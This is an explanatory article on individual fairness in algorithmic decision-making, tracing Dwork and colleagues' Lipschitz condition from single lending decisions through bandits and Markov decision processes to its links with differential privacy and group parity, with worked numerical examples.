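# Individual fairness: treating like individuals alike, from single decisions to reinforcement learning with long-term discounted rewards

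## What is individual fairness, and how does a learning agent make decisions?

Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar with respect to the task at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined it mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* for single decisions, such as approving a loan or admitting a student. Starting in 2016, a group at the University of Pennsylvania extended it to algorithms that learn by acting, and then to algorithms whose decisions change the choices they face later.

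Two people ask the same bank for the same loan on the same day. They have equal incomes and debts, have repaid earlier loans equally well, and don't differ in any other way that bears on the loan. The bank approves one and refuses the other. Even if nobody is entitled to a loan, the refused applicant has a complaint, which she would not have if the bank had refused both. Philosophers call this kind of complaint comparative, and individual fairness is a comparative notion of fairness. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the difference between comparative and noncomparative fairness with admissions to a music school. One can compare the decisions on two applicants who seem about equally qualified, or ask whether the decision on a single applicant respected her ability to succeed.

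### The principle and its gap

The bank seems to have broken the rule "treat like cases alike", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces to Plato and Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle states the rule as a proportion between two people and their shares. If persons A and B stand in a certain ratio of merit, their shares C and D should stand in the same ratio, A : B = C : D. People of equal merit must therefore get equal shares, and people of unequal merit must get unequal shares. Quarrels begin when this is violated in either direction. The modern condition is looser, because it limits how differently a bank may treat two similar applicants but allows the bank to treat very different applicants the same.

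Aristotle says everyone agrees that shares should follow merit in some sense, but people mean different things by merit. Democrats mean the status of a free man, oligarchs mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy mean excellence. In the *Politics*, he asks, "equality or inequality of what?" He gives the example of equally skilled flute players, among whom the better-born have no claim to better flutes, because their birth does not make them play better. The best flute should go to the best player, even one far inferior in birth and beauty.

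The relevant respect is easy to find for flutes, because everybody knows what a flute is for, but harder to find for political office. Aristotle rejected height and complexion as grounds for holding office, but he accepted that the rich and the free-born have good reason to claim it, because a state needs taxpayers and free men. Few readers today would draw the line between relevant and irrelevant differences where he did. A lender has to draw a similar line when it decides whether postcode, occupation or length of credit history makes two applicants different.

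The principle of treating like cases alike can't decide a case by itself, so people who accept it can still disagree completely about one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes such a disagreement over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One side demanded that two people who are equally likely to reoffend receive the same score, and the other that two people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. Both demands are ways of treating like cases alike. Some critics go further and call the principle empty.

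### Why research compared groups

Before 2011, most quantitative work on fairness compared groups that the law had already named, rather than pairs of individuals. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini list the characteristics in US federal law as race, colour, religion, nationality, sex, marital status, age and pregnancy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids discrimination in credit.

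Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace how such laws affected research. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought public scrutiny to the tests that schools and employers used, and between 1966 and 1976 testing specialists developed many of the fairness definitions that computer scientists later rediscovered. T. Anne Cleary, for instance, considered a test biased if the grades it predicted for members of a subgroup were consistently too high or too low. Hutchinson and Mitchell tabulate sixteen criteria from that decade and class only one as purely about individuals. Robert Guion proposed it in 1966, defining unfair discrimination in employment as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of being hired for it.

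Guion also saw why his definition would be hard to use. An employer can observe whether a new employee succeeds, but must use a model to estimate how likely success was at the time of the interview. A group's success and selection rates can be counted directly, which probably did as much as the law to keep attention on groups. This wave of research largely ended after 1976, with no agreement on which criterion to prefer.

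The simplest group criterion is statistical parity, the requirement that outcomes be distributed equally across groups. For a bank that says yes or no, Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, write it as an equality between two approval rates:

P(approve | group 0) = P(approve | group 1)

If the bank approves 50 per cent of the applicants in one group, it must approve 50 per cent in the other. Carey and Wu also give a relaxed version, in which the ratio of the two rates only has to exceed a threshold. A common choice is 0.8, to match the "four-fifths rule", which American law uses as a rough test of disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a group harms that group more than others. Approval rates of 50 and 45 per cent have a ratio of 0.9 and pass the test, while rates of 50 and 35 per cent have a ratio of 0.7 and fail. Richard Darlington described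 an early form of statistical parity in 1971, which required zero correlation between test scores and group membership, but he discussed it only briefly.

Computer scientists studying discrimination also started from groups. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) searched past credit decisions for discriminatory rules and showed that deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not guarantee a fair result. Their later paper explains why with made-up figures. Suppose a lender puts 25 per cent of New Yorkers in its "bad credit" class, but 95 per cent of the people in one neighbourhood. The lender's records do not mention race, but census data show that 80 per cent of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Ruggieri and colleagues derive from these numbers that the lender gives at least 94 per cent of the neighbourhood's black residents the bad rating,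 more than three and a half times the rate for the city. The method can find such cases of discrimination in very large files, but an analyst must first list the groups that might be suffering from it.

The weight of group comparisons in American lending law is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act long referred to an "effects test", under which a lender's practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, gave July 21 as the rule's effective date and thought it unclear whether courts would accept the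 bureau's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

Statistical parity does not guarantee that the bank will treat the two similar applicants alike. The bank can approve exactly half of each group and still approve one applicant and reject the other, whether or not they belong to the same group.

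### Comparing two people

To compare individuals directly, Dwork and colleagues need two things. One is a randomised classifier, a rule that gives each person a probability for each outcome instead of a fixed outcome. For example, a bank might approve one applicant with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.68, then make each decision by a random draw. A fixed rule needs a cut-off, and two nearly identical applicants who fall just on either side of it get opposite answers. Probabilities can change gradually from one applicant to the next.

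Individual fairness also needs a measure of how alike two people are. A similarity metric is a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between persons x and y for a particular task, with 0 for people who are alike. A nurse and a teacher with the same income, debts and repayment record might be at distance 0 for a car loan but very far apart for a job on a hospital ward. The bank is free to use the metric for different goals. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one advertiser could use a creditworthiness metric to aim a product at people with low credit, and another could use it to find people with good credit. The Lipschitz condition ties the metric to the classifier by requiring that two people's outcome probabilities differ by no more than the distance between them.

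### A lender that has to learn

Real lenders find out who repays by lending, whereas the discussion so far treats a decision as a single event, made by someone who already has the facts. The simplest model of this kind of learning is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The learner repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", whose average rewards it does not know at the start, and its choices do not change the later options. As Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) explain in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives only the reward of the arm it chose. A bank that refuses someone therefore never discovers whether that person would have repaid. It has to use some loans to learn about applicants it knows little about, while also making money from what it already knows.

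Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always making the best choice. Suppose a bank makes one loan per round, choosing from two pools of applicants, and a loan earns an average of 10 dollars in the first pool and 7 in the second. If 30 of the first 100 loans go to the second pool, the regret is 30 × (10 − 7) = 90 dollars. Gajane and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve the lowest possible regret and still behave unacceptably by a standard of fairness, so a fair learner has to meet that standard as well as keep regret low.

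Exploration can change who gets a chance. Gajane and colleagues report an experiment by Li and co-workers, who treated the choice of whom to interview as a bandit problem in which the learner first sees some information about each candidate. They used the records of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. Their method more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those it selected and raised the quality of the selection, measured by the applicants' likelihood of being hired. Methods that only learned to imitate past successes also improved hiring rates, but picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These results come from one firm's old records and concern groups rather than individuals, but they show that the rule for learning can matter to applicants as much as the rule for deciding.

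### When a decision changes the next one

In a bandit problem, the learner has the same arms to choose from in every round, whatever it did before. In lending, however, a loan changes the borrower's record for the next year, improving it if they repay and worsening it if they took on too much debt. Gajane and colleagues cite several studies in which a fairness rule designed for a one-off decision harmed the groups concerned because it ignored this kind of feedback.

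The standard model for such cases is the Markov decision process (MDP). An agent, here the bank, is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that may or may not be known. The state might be a customer's current credit record, the actions might be to lend or to decline, and the reward might be the bank's profit in that round. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "lend with probability 0.6 to a customer with no credit record". It has the same form as a randomised classifier, but the bank's current actions affect which states it meets later.

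The agent also needs a way to weigh profit now against profit later. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1 by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its face value. A reward of 1 in every round, starting now, is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

in total. At γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, and at γ = 0.5 it is 2. An agent with γ = 0.5 gets three quarters of that value from the first two rounds alone; with γ = 0.9 those rounds contribute less than a fifth.

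Q*(s, a) puts these pieces together. It is the expected discounted total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If r is the reward in this round and s′ the state that follows, then

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

A hypothetical bank loses 2 on average on a customer's first loan, because checking new customers is expensive and some of them default. After that loan the customer is established, and every later loan earns 1. At γ = 0.9, an established customer is worth 10, so lending to a new one has a Q* of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Declining now and lending in the next round has a Q* of only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the bank should lend now. At γ = 0.5, an established customer is worth 2, so lending to a new one has a Q* of −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1. Declining for good is worth 0, so the bank should decline. The better action for the same customer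 changes because the bank gives future rewards more weight at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.5.

Likeness is harder to define when decisions affect the future. Measured by this round's profit, a loan to an established customer is worth 1 and a loan to a new customer is worth −2, so a bank has good reason to treat them differently. Measured by Q* at γ = 0.9, the loans are worth 10 and 7, a much smaller gap in proportion. Likeness can also change over time. Two new customers may be identical today, but if the bank lends to only one of them, its decision will have made them different by next year, because one will have a record and the other still won't. A definition of individual fairness for such decisions therefore has to specify in what respect two people, or two choices, must be alike.

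## How did Dwork and colleagues turn the principle into a mathematical condition?

Cynthia Dwork came to fairness from research on privacy, where she is best known for differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics from a database without revealing who is in it. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), she said she had wanted a new problem with some social purpose. She expected algorithms to influence which advertisements people see, who gets a loan and who gets into college. She wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* with Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel. They released it in November 2011 and formally published it in 2012.

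Their main example came from an August 2010 Wall Street Journal article, *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*. It described a tracking company called x+1, which could infer a great deal about a person from one click on a website. The company correctly identified one visitor as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. Capital One used x+1's calculations to decide instantly which credit cards to show first-time visitors. According to Dwork and colleagues, x+1 assigned each person to one of 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", had a median household income of just over $50,000 and consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education.

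Dwork and colleagues were worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. Capital One's spokeswoman, quoted in Fox News' *Online Advertisers Know All but Your Name*, said the bank suggested cards but let visitors explore all of them. But a bank can steer visitors without refusing them any card, because someone who sees only the expensive card may never look for the cheaper one.

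### The vendor and the data owner

The framework involves a vendor, which wants to classify people, and a data owner, a trusted party that holds their data. In the example, Capital One is the vendor and x+1 is the data owner. Dwork and colleagues left the classification to the data owner because they did not want to rely on the vendor's good intentions.

The vendor expresses its preferences through a loss function L(x, a), which gives its loss if person x receives outcome a. The vendor can base this function on any market research and does not have to justify it. An outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, supplies the similarity metric, which is public. The data owner then chooses the rule with the lowest loss for the vendor from those the metric permits. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) point out in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that this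 arrangement lets the metric's designers use sensitive attributes that the classifier itself may not use.

The arrangement relies on trusting the data owner to apply the metric. In the credit card example, the data owner is a tracking company that works for the vendor, so somebody would have to check that it did.

### Why ignoring protected attributes fails

A simpler remedy is to delete protected attributes from the data, which Dwork and colleagues call "fairness through blindness". It fails because of what they call redundant encodings, other data that reveal the deleted attribute, as neighbourhood revealed race in the lending figures of Ruggieri and colleagues. Months of browsing history contain many more, and the vendor may not know they are there. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested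 in men. Deleting his own answers from his profile would almost certainly not have hidden that interest.

Blindness to group membership can also make a classifier less accurate. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students towards science and engineering, while the majority steers its most talented students towards finance. An employer who selects finance students will find talent overall, because the majority is much larger, but will pick the wrong members of the minority. To avoid this mistake, the employer has to know which group each student belongs to and treat a minority engineering student as similar to a majority finance student. A good similarity metric may therefore need to use group membership. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that the "awareness" in the paper's title means this kind of cross-cultural awareness.

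### The Lipschitz condition

Let V be the set of people, A the set of possible outcomes, and M(x) the probability distribution over outcomes that a randomised classifier M gives person x. The Lipschitz condition is that, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The right side is the similarity metric d, and the left side is D, a distance between the two people's probability distributions. If d(x, y) = 0, the two must face the same probabilities. The metric must never be negative, be the same in both directions and put each person at distance 0 from herself. The basic definition needs nothing else, but some of the later results also need the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route.

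Dwork and colleagues considered two choices of D. The first is the statistical distance, half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Suppose a lender shows each visitor one of three cards. One visitor sees them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The statistical distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the lender complies if the metric puts the visitors at least 0.1 apart. When there are only two outcomes, approve and refuse, the statistical distance is the difference between the two approval probabilities.

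The second choice compares probabilities by their ratio:

D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of log max{ P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a) }

Under this relative measure, two people at distance 0.1 must have probabilities of each outcome that differ by a factor of at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. If a bank approves one applicant with probability 0.7, it must approve an applicant at distance 0.1 with probability between about 0.668 and 0.729. The range is this narrow because the factor also applies to the probability of refusal, which is 0.3 for the first applicant. The statistical distance would allow any approval probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

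The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. At a statistical distance of 0.1, one person may have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the best card while the other has none. This cannot happen at any finite distance under the relative measure, because if one person's probability is zero, the other's must be too. The two measures also need metrics with different scales. The statistical distance never exceeds 1, so the metric has to put very dissimilar people at a distance close to 1. With the relative measure, which has no upper limit, people are similar if d is far below 1, and at d = 3 their probabilities can differ by a factor of about 20, which hardly constrains the vendor. Dwork and colleagues thought the relative measure potentially better for this reason. It is also stricter. D_tv is never larger than D_∞, so any rule that satisfies the condition under D_∞ also satisfies it under D_tv.

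Later papers vary the formula. Kim and colleagues allow a small slack τ, so that two predictions may differ by d(x, y) + τ. Others multiply the distance by a constant L. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that this version is equivalent to a kind of stability, in which a change that moves a person by at most ρ moves her prediction by at most L × ρ. The condition therefore also limits how much an applicant can gain from small changes to her record. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), which applies the condition to language models answering questions with several options, adds a requirement that the original lacks, that dissimilar cases should receive different predictions.

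### Why the classifier must be randomised

A rule without randomness gives each person one outcome with probability 1. The statistical distance between two people's outcomes is then 0 if they get the same answer and 1 if they don't, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same answer. Suppose the bank can line up its applicants from weakest to strongest so that each is less than 1 away from the next. Each applicant must then get the same answer as the next, so the bank can only approve everybody or nobody.

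Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, consider applicants whose features vary continuously. Their result implies that any fixed rule that approves some of these applicants and refuses others breaks the condition, even if we loosen the condition by multiplying every distance by a large constant and then adding 0.99.

Random decisions can still treat identical applicants differently. The condition requires a bank to give two applicants with identical records the same chance of a loan. If that chance is 50 per cent and the bank makes a separate draw for each, half the time it will approve one and refuse the other. The refused applicant may not be satisfied to hear that their chances were equal. Wu and colleagues add that the same person may get different answers on different attempts. Repeated attempts can also widen a gap that the condition permits. If two applicants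 have a 10 and a 5 per cent chance of approval per attempt, then after ten independent attempts their chances of at least one approval are about 65 and 40 per cent, so the gap has grown from 5 to about 25 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues show that a bank can avoid much of this by making one draw for everybody. It picks a random threshold r between 0 and 1 and approves every applicant whose approval probability is at least r. Applicants with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.68 then get opposite answers only if r falls between them, which happens 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent with separate draws. No other method preserves fairness better, but the total number of loans becomes less predictable. If every applicant has a probability of 0.5, the bank approves all of them or none. Wu and colleagues also construct a compromise in which similar applicants usually share a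 threshold and dissimilar ones usually do not. It keeps the total steadier and weakens the fairness guarantee only modestly.

### The fairness linear program

Many rules satisfy the Lipschitz condition, including any rule that gives everyone the same probabilities. The data owner has to find the one that costs the vendor least:

minimise the average over x of Σ M(x)(a) · L(x, a), summing over outcomes a

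subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y

with M(x) a probability distribution for every x

For both choices of D, this is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, which are the probabilities M(x)(a). Under the relative measure, for instance, each constraint has the form M(x)(a) ≤ e^d(x,y) · M(y)(a), where e^d(x,y) is a constant once the metric is fixed. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently, and the size of this one grows only polynomially with the number of people and outcomes.

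A bank has three applicants, A, B and C, with d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.4 and d(A, C) = 0.5. It expects to gain 1 by lending to A, and to lose 0.6 on B and 1 on C. Under the statistical distance, the solution is as follows.

| Applicant | Bank's gain from lending | Best approval probability without the condition | Best approval probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
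| C | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected total gain | | 1 | 0.26 |

Without the condition, the bank lends only to A. With it, A's probability can be at most 0.5 while C's stays at 0, and B's must be within 0.1 of A's. Above 0.1, each increase in A's probability therefore requires an equal increase in B's, and the bank gains 1 and loses 0.6 per unit. The bank raises A to 0.5 and B to 0.4, and expects to gain 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26. Raising A further would require raising both B and C, and the bank would then lose 1.6 for every 1 it gained.

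The condition hurts A as well as the bank. If C had never applied, the best loan probabilities would be 1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the bank's expected total would be 0.46. C's application halves A's chance of a loan, although C has no chance of getting one. The best probabilities also depend on how much the bank would lose by lending to B. If that loss were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the bank would lend to B with probability 0 and to A with probability 0.1, for an expected total of 0.1.

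The choice of D can change the result. Under the relative measure, with the same three distances, B's probability must be at least 0.905 times A's, and C's at least 0.607 times A's. For every unit the bank gained on A, it would lose at least 0.54 on B and 0.61 on C, so it does best by lending to nobody. A distance of 0.5 means that two applicants are quite far apart under the statistical distance but still rather similar under the relative measure, so a metric made for one can't simply be used with the other.

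The Lipschitz condition is a hard constraint, so a vendor can't get an exception by claiming an enormous loss. This prevents some deliberate abuses, such as what Dwork and colleagues call "reverse tokenism", in which a bank refuses one obviously well-qualified majority applicant so that it can point to her when a minority applicant complains of discrimination. Under the condition, the bank could not single her out, because it would also have to give everyone similar to her a low chance of a loan.

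A hard constraint on every pair may also be too strict. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that a few difficult comparisons can force large changes in a model and make its predictions worse, much as C's application did to A. They also point out that a list of pairs that violate the constraint does not directly show which person received an odd prediction. They compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, giving the most similar people the most weight, and treat a large gap as a warning.

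If a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition for all neighbouring pairs, these gaps must be small, but small gaps do not guarantee the condition. A person with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally similar neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9 has a gap of zero, although she differs from each of them by 0.4. A person with no neighbours also has a gap of zero, so Zhao and Ng separately report how many people have neighbours. Their score is useful for finding predictions to review, but it does not provide the guarantee for each pair that made the original condition attractive.

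The linear program is also limited, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, because it finds probabilities only for the people in V. A data owner with only a sample of the population needs a further method to extend the rule to everyone else.

### What the vendor can do with the outcome

In the advertising example, the data owner's outcomes are categories such as "White Picket Fences", and the vendor then decides which card to show people in each category. Dwork and colleagues proved that this second step can't break the Lipschitz condition. If M satisfies the condition under either choice of D, and f is any function of the outcome, random or not, then M followed by f satisfies it too. They call this the post-processing property.

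Merging or reshuffling categories can reduce the statistical distance between two people but can't increase it. Suppose that two visitors fall into three categories with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the statistical distance between them is 0.1. If Capital One shows a gold card to visitors in the first two categories and a basic card to those in the third, the two visitors see the gold card with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, and the distance is still 0.1. If it shows the gold card to the first and third categories instead, both probabilities are 0.7 and the distance is 0.

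The data owner therefore doesn't have to inspect what the vendor does with the categories. But the guarantee holds only if the vendor bases its decision on the category alone. If Capital One also looks at the visitor's postcode, the guarantee does not apply.

### The link to differential privacy

The relative measure D_∞ came from differential privacy, Dwork's earlier field. In that setting, a curator holds a database and gives slightly random answers to an analyst's questions. The answers satisfy ε-differential privacy if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can make an answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

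Dwork and colleagues showed that differential privacy is a special case of the Lipschitz condition. Let V be a set of databases instead of a set of people, and let the distance d between two databases be ε times the number of records that are in one but not in the other. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if and only if it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with D_∞ and this d. Two databases that differ in one record are at distance ε, so the Lipschitz condition gives the privacy guarantee directly. In the other direction, any database can be turned into any other by adding or removing one record at a time. If two databases differ in three records, each of the three steps changes the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so the total change is at most a factor of e^(3ε), as the Lipschitz condition requires.

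Individual fairness generalises differential privacy by replacing databases with people, and the number of records in which two databases differ with any metric between people. The vendor takes the place of the analyst, but wants what it considers the most accurate classification of a person rather than an accurate answer about a database. The version of the condition that uses statistical distance has no exact counterpart in differential privacy, because differential privacy limits ratios of probabilities.

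Privacy researchers have generalised their definition in the same way. In *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues define privacy for any set of secrets with a distance between them. A phone user might not mind revealing that she is in Paris rather than New York, but might want to hide where in Paris she is. If the metric is geographical distance, nearby places must produce any given output with nearly the same probability, but distant places need not. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues count Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition as an instance of this idea. *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) continues work on such mechanisms.

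The main difference is where the metric comes from. The distance between two databases is the number of records in which they differ, but no such count measures how different two loan applicants are. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she considered fairness a much harder problem than privacy for this reason.

### The exponential mechanism

The fairness linear program has at least one constraint for every pair of people. A thousand applicants therefore require at least about half a million constraints, and a million applicants require at least about half a trillion. Because of this, Dwork and colleagues also proposed a formula that avoids the optimisation. It is a version of the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar developed for differential privacy in 2007.

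The outcome for a person x is now a member of the population, y, who serves as her stand-in. The closer y is to x, the likelier the mechanism is to choose y:

E(x)(y) = e^(−d(x,y)) / Z_x, where Z_x is the sum of e^(−d(x,y)) over all y

For applicant A in the lending example, the weights are 1 for A, e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 for B and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24.

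Dwork and colleagues state that this mechanism satisfies the Lipschitz condition under D_∞, but the formula as written can violate it, as it does for these three applicants. C is her own stand-in with probability 0.44, while A gets C as a stand-in with probability 0.24. The first probability is more than 1.8 times the second, but the distance of 0.5 between A and C permits a factor of only e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Moving from A to C changes both the weight and the sum Z, each by a factor of up to e^d, so a probability can change by a factor of up to e^(2d). Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) give the same factor of 2 in their analysis of the exponential mechanism in *Optimal Approximation*.

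*Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (2024) halves the exponent to −d(x,y)/2, which fixes the formula and lowers the ratio between C's and A's probabilities to about 1.35. According to *Generalized Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2016), the extra factor disappears when the sum is the same for every input, as it would be if everyone had the same number of neighbours at each distance. The correction changes the constants in the results that follow but not their form.

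Dwork and colleagues measured the vendor's loss by the average distance between a person and her stand-in. This average is small only if nearby people outweigh distant ones. Each distant person has a tiny weight, but there may be very many of them. How fast their number grows with distance depends on the metric's doubling dimension. A ball of radius R is the set of all people within distance R of someone, and the doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of radius R/2 can always cover a ball of radius R. On a line, two intervals cover one that is twice as long, so k = 1. Covering a disc in the plane takes seven discs of half the radius, so k is about 3. If a single score determined how similar borrowers are, k would be about 1, and it grows with the number of independent ways people can differ.

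Dwork and colleagues proved that if the metric has bounded doubling dimension and people are not packed too closely together, the average distance to the stand-in stays below a constant, however large the population. The number of people within distance r grows roughly like a power of r, while their weights shrink exponentially with distance, so distant people contribute little in total. But the constant grows at least exponentially with k. If some people are too close together, the data owner can apply the mechanism to a smaller, more widely spaced set of representatives and treat everyone else like the nearest one. If everyone is within ε of a representative, this adds at most ε to the loss and 2ε to the permitted difference between two people.

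Dwork and colleagues also proved that some loss is unavoidable. For every k of at least 2, there are populations with a doubling dimension proportional to k in which any rule that satisfies the condition under D_∞ has an average loss at least proportional to k. In their construction, a typical person x has about 4^k neighbours within distance k who are far from one another. A rule with a small loss would have to give most of these neighbours a nearby stand-in at least half the time. By the Lipschitz condition, it would then have to give x a stand-in near each such neighbour with probability at least e^(−k)/2. Since 4^k grows faster than e^k, these probabilities add up to more than 1 once k is large, which is impossible. Any fair rule of this kind may therefore have to give up more accuracy when people can differ in more independent ways. Dwork and colleagues left open whether the smallest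 achievable loss is closer to the linear lower bound or to the much larger upper bound.

Epasto and colleagues later found that the exponential mechanism is close to the best possible for the related problem of choosing among n options according to their values, such as n credit cards with a score for each. Among all rules whose choice is on average within δ of the best value, the exponential mechanism is about as insensitive to changes in the values as possible, if changes in the probabilities are measured by D_∞ or a similar measure. No rule that is smooth in this sense always picks an option within δ of the best. Epasto and colleagues constructed a rule that does, and that is smooth when measured by the statistical distance, which adds up the differences in probability. A vendor that must never show a customer a very unsuitable card therefore has a reason to prefer the statistical distance.

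## When does fairness to individuals also give fairness to groups?

The Lipschitz condition does not involve groups, so a bank can satisfy it and still approve one group far more often than another. Statistical parity rules this out by requiring that groups receive every outcome at equal rates. It also hides group membership, because an observer can't infer anything about a person's group from her outcome. Dwork and colleagues thought parity inadequate as a general definition of fairness, but they worked out when their own condition produces it.

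### Parity with the wrong people

"Fairness Through Awareness" gives three examples of rules that satisfy parity and still treat individuals badly. In the first, an employer recruits finance students, but the most talented minority students study science and engineering. The employer can hire equal shares of both groups and still pick the wrong members of the minority.

The second example is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank lends to 30 per cent of each group, but in the minority it deliberately picks the people least likely to repay. When they default, the bank has a record that seems to justify refusing the minority in future. A careless bank that picks minority borrowers at random builds a similar record unintentionally. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky told Dwork and colleagues that something like this apparently happens in hiring. Auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates,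 but firms take less care to invite the strongest ones.

Lecture notes by de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with eight people, split into two groups that each have two qualified and two unqualified members. A classifier accepts the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of the other. It accepts half of each group, so parity holds, but every decision in the second group is wrong.

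The third example is subset targeting, which is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for parts of it. Suppose the law protects HIV-positive people, 5 per cent of whom have AIDS. A vendor puts everyone with AIDS into one category, together with a random 5 per cent of HIV-negative people, and everyone else into another. HIV-positive and HIV-negative people fall into the first category at the same rate. If the vendor refuses to serve that category, it excludes every customer with AIDS but only 5 per cent of its HIV-negative customers.

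Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that the first two problems become less severe if the vendor must use the most accurate rule that satisfies parity, because it then has to select carefully in every group. They do not claim this for subset targeting. The remedy works only if someone can enforce this requirement, and a vendor trying to give the minority a bad record would resist it.

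An appendix by Dwork and colleagues, the "Catalog of Evils", lists six practices that they wanted to prevent:

- open discrimination against members of a protected group
- discrimination through redundant encodings
- redlining, in which lenders deny or limit services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour
- cutting off any segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented, even if it is not a majority there
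- the self-fulfilling prophecy
- reverse tokenism

They wrote that their definition of fairness rules out these practices. For at least the fourth, whether it does depends on how far apart the metric places the groups.

### The Earthmover distance

Picture group S as a heap of earth, spread over the points where its members sit in the similarity metric, and group T as a second heap of the same weight. The Earthmover distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, is the least total distance over which one must move the first heap to give it the shape of the second. Each heap weighs 1, whatever the size of the group, so the result is an average distance per person:

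d_EM(S, T) = the smallest possible value of Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y), summing over all x and y

Here h(x, y) is the share of group S that moves from point x to point y. The shares leaving x must add up to the share of S at x, and the shares arriving at y must add up to the share of T at y.

Dwork and colleagues defined the bias between two groups as the largest gap in approval rates that any classifier satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce. They proved that, if the metric obeys the triangle inequality and the statistical distance measures the difference between outcomes, then

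bias(S, T) ≤ d_EM(S, T)

and the two are equal if no two people are more than 1 apart.

Suppose half of group S is at point x and half at point y, all of group T is at y, and d(x, y) = 0.3. Turning S into T means moving half of S a distance of 0.3, so the Earthmover distance is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The groups' approval rates can therefore differ by at most 15 percentage points. A bank reaches this limit if it approves people at x with probability 0.8 and people at y with probability 0.5, which gives average approval rates of 0.65 for S and 0.5 for T.

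To prove the upper bound, we pair members of S with members of T, using a pairing (called a coupling) that makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible. This smallest average is the Earthmover distance. The approval probabilities within each pair differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so the gap between the group averages can't exceed the Earthmover distance.

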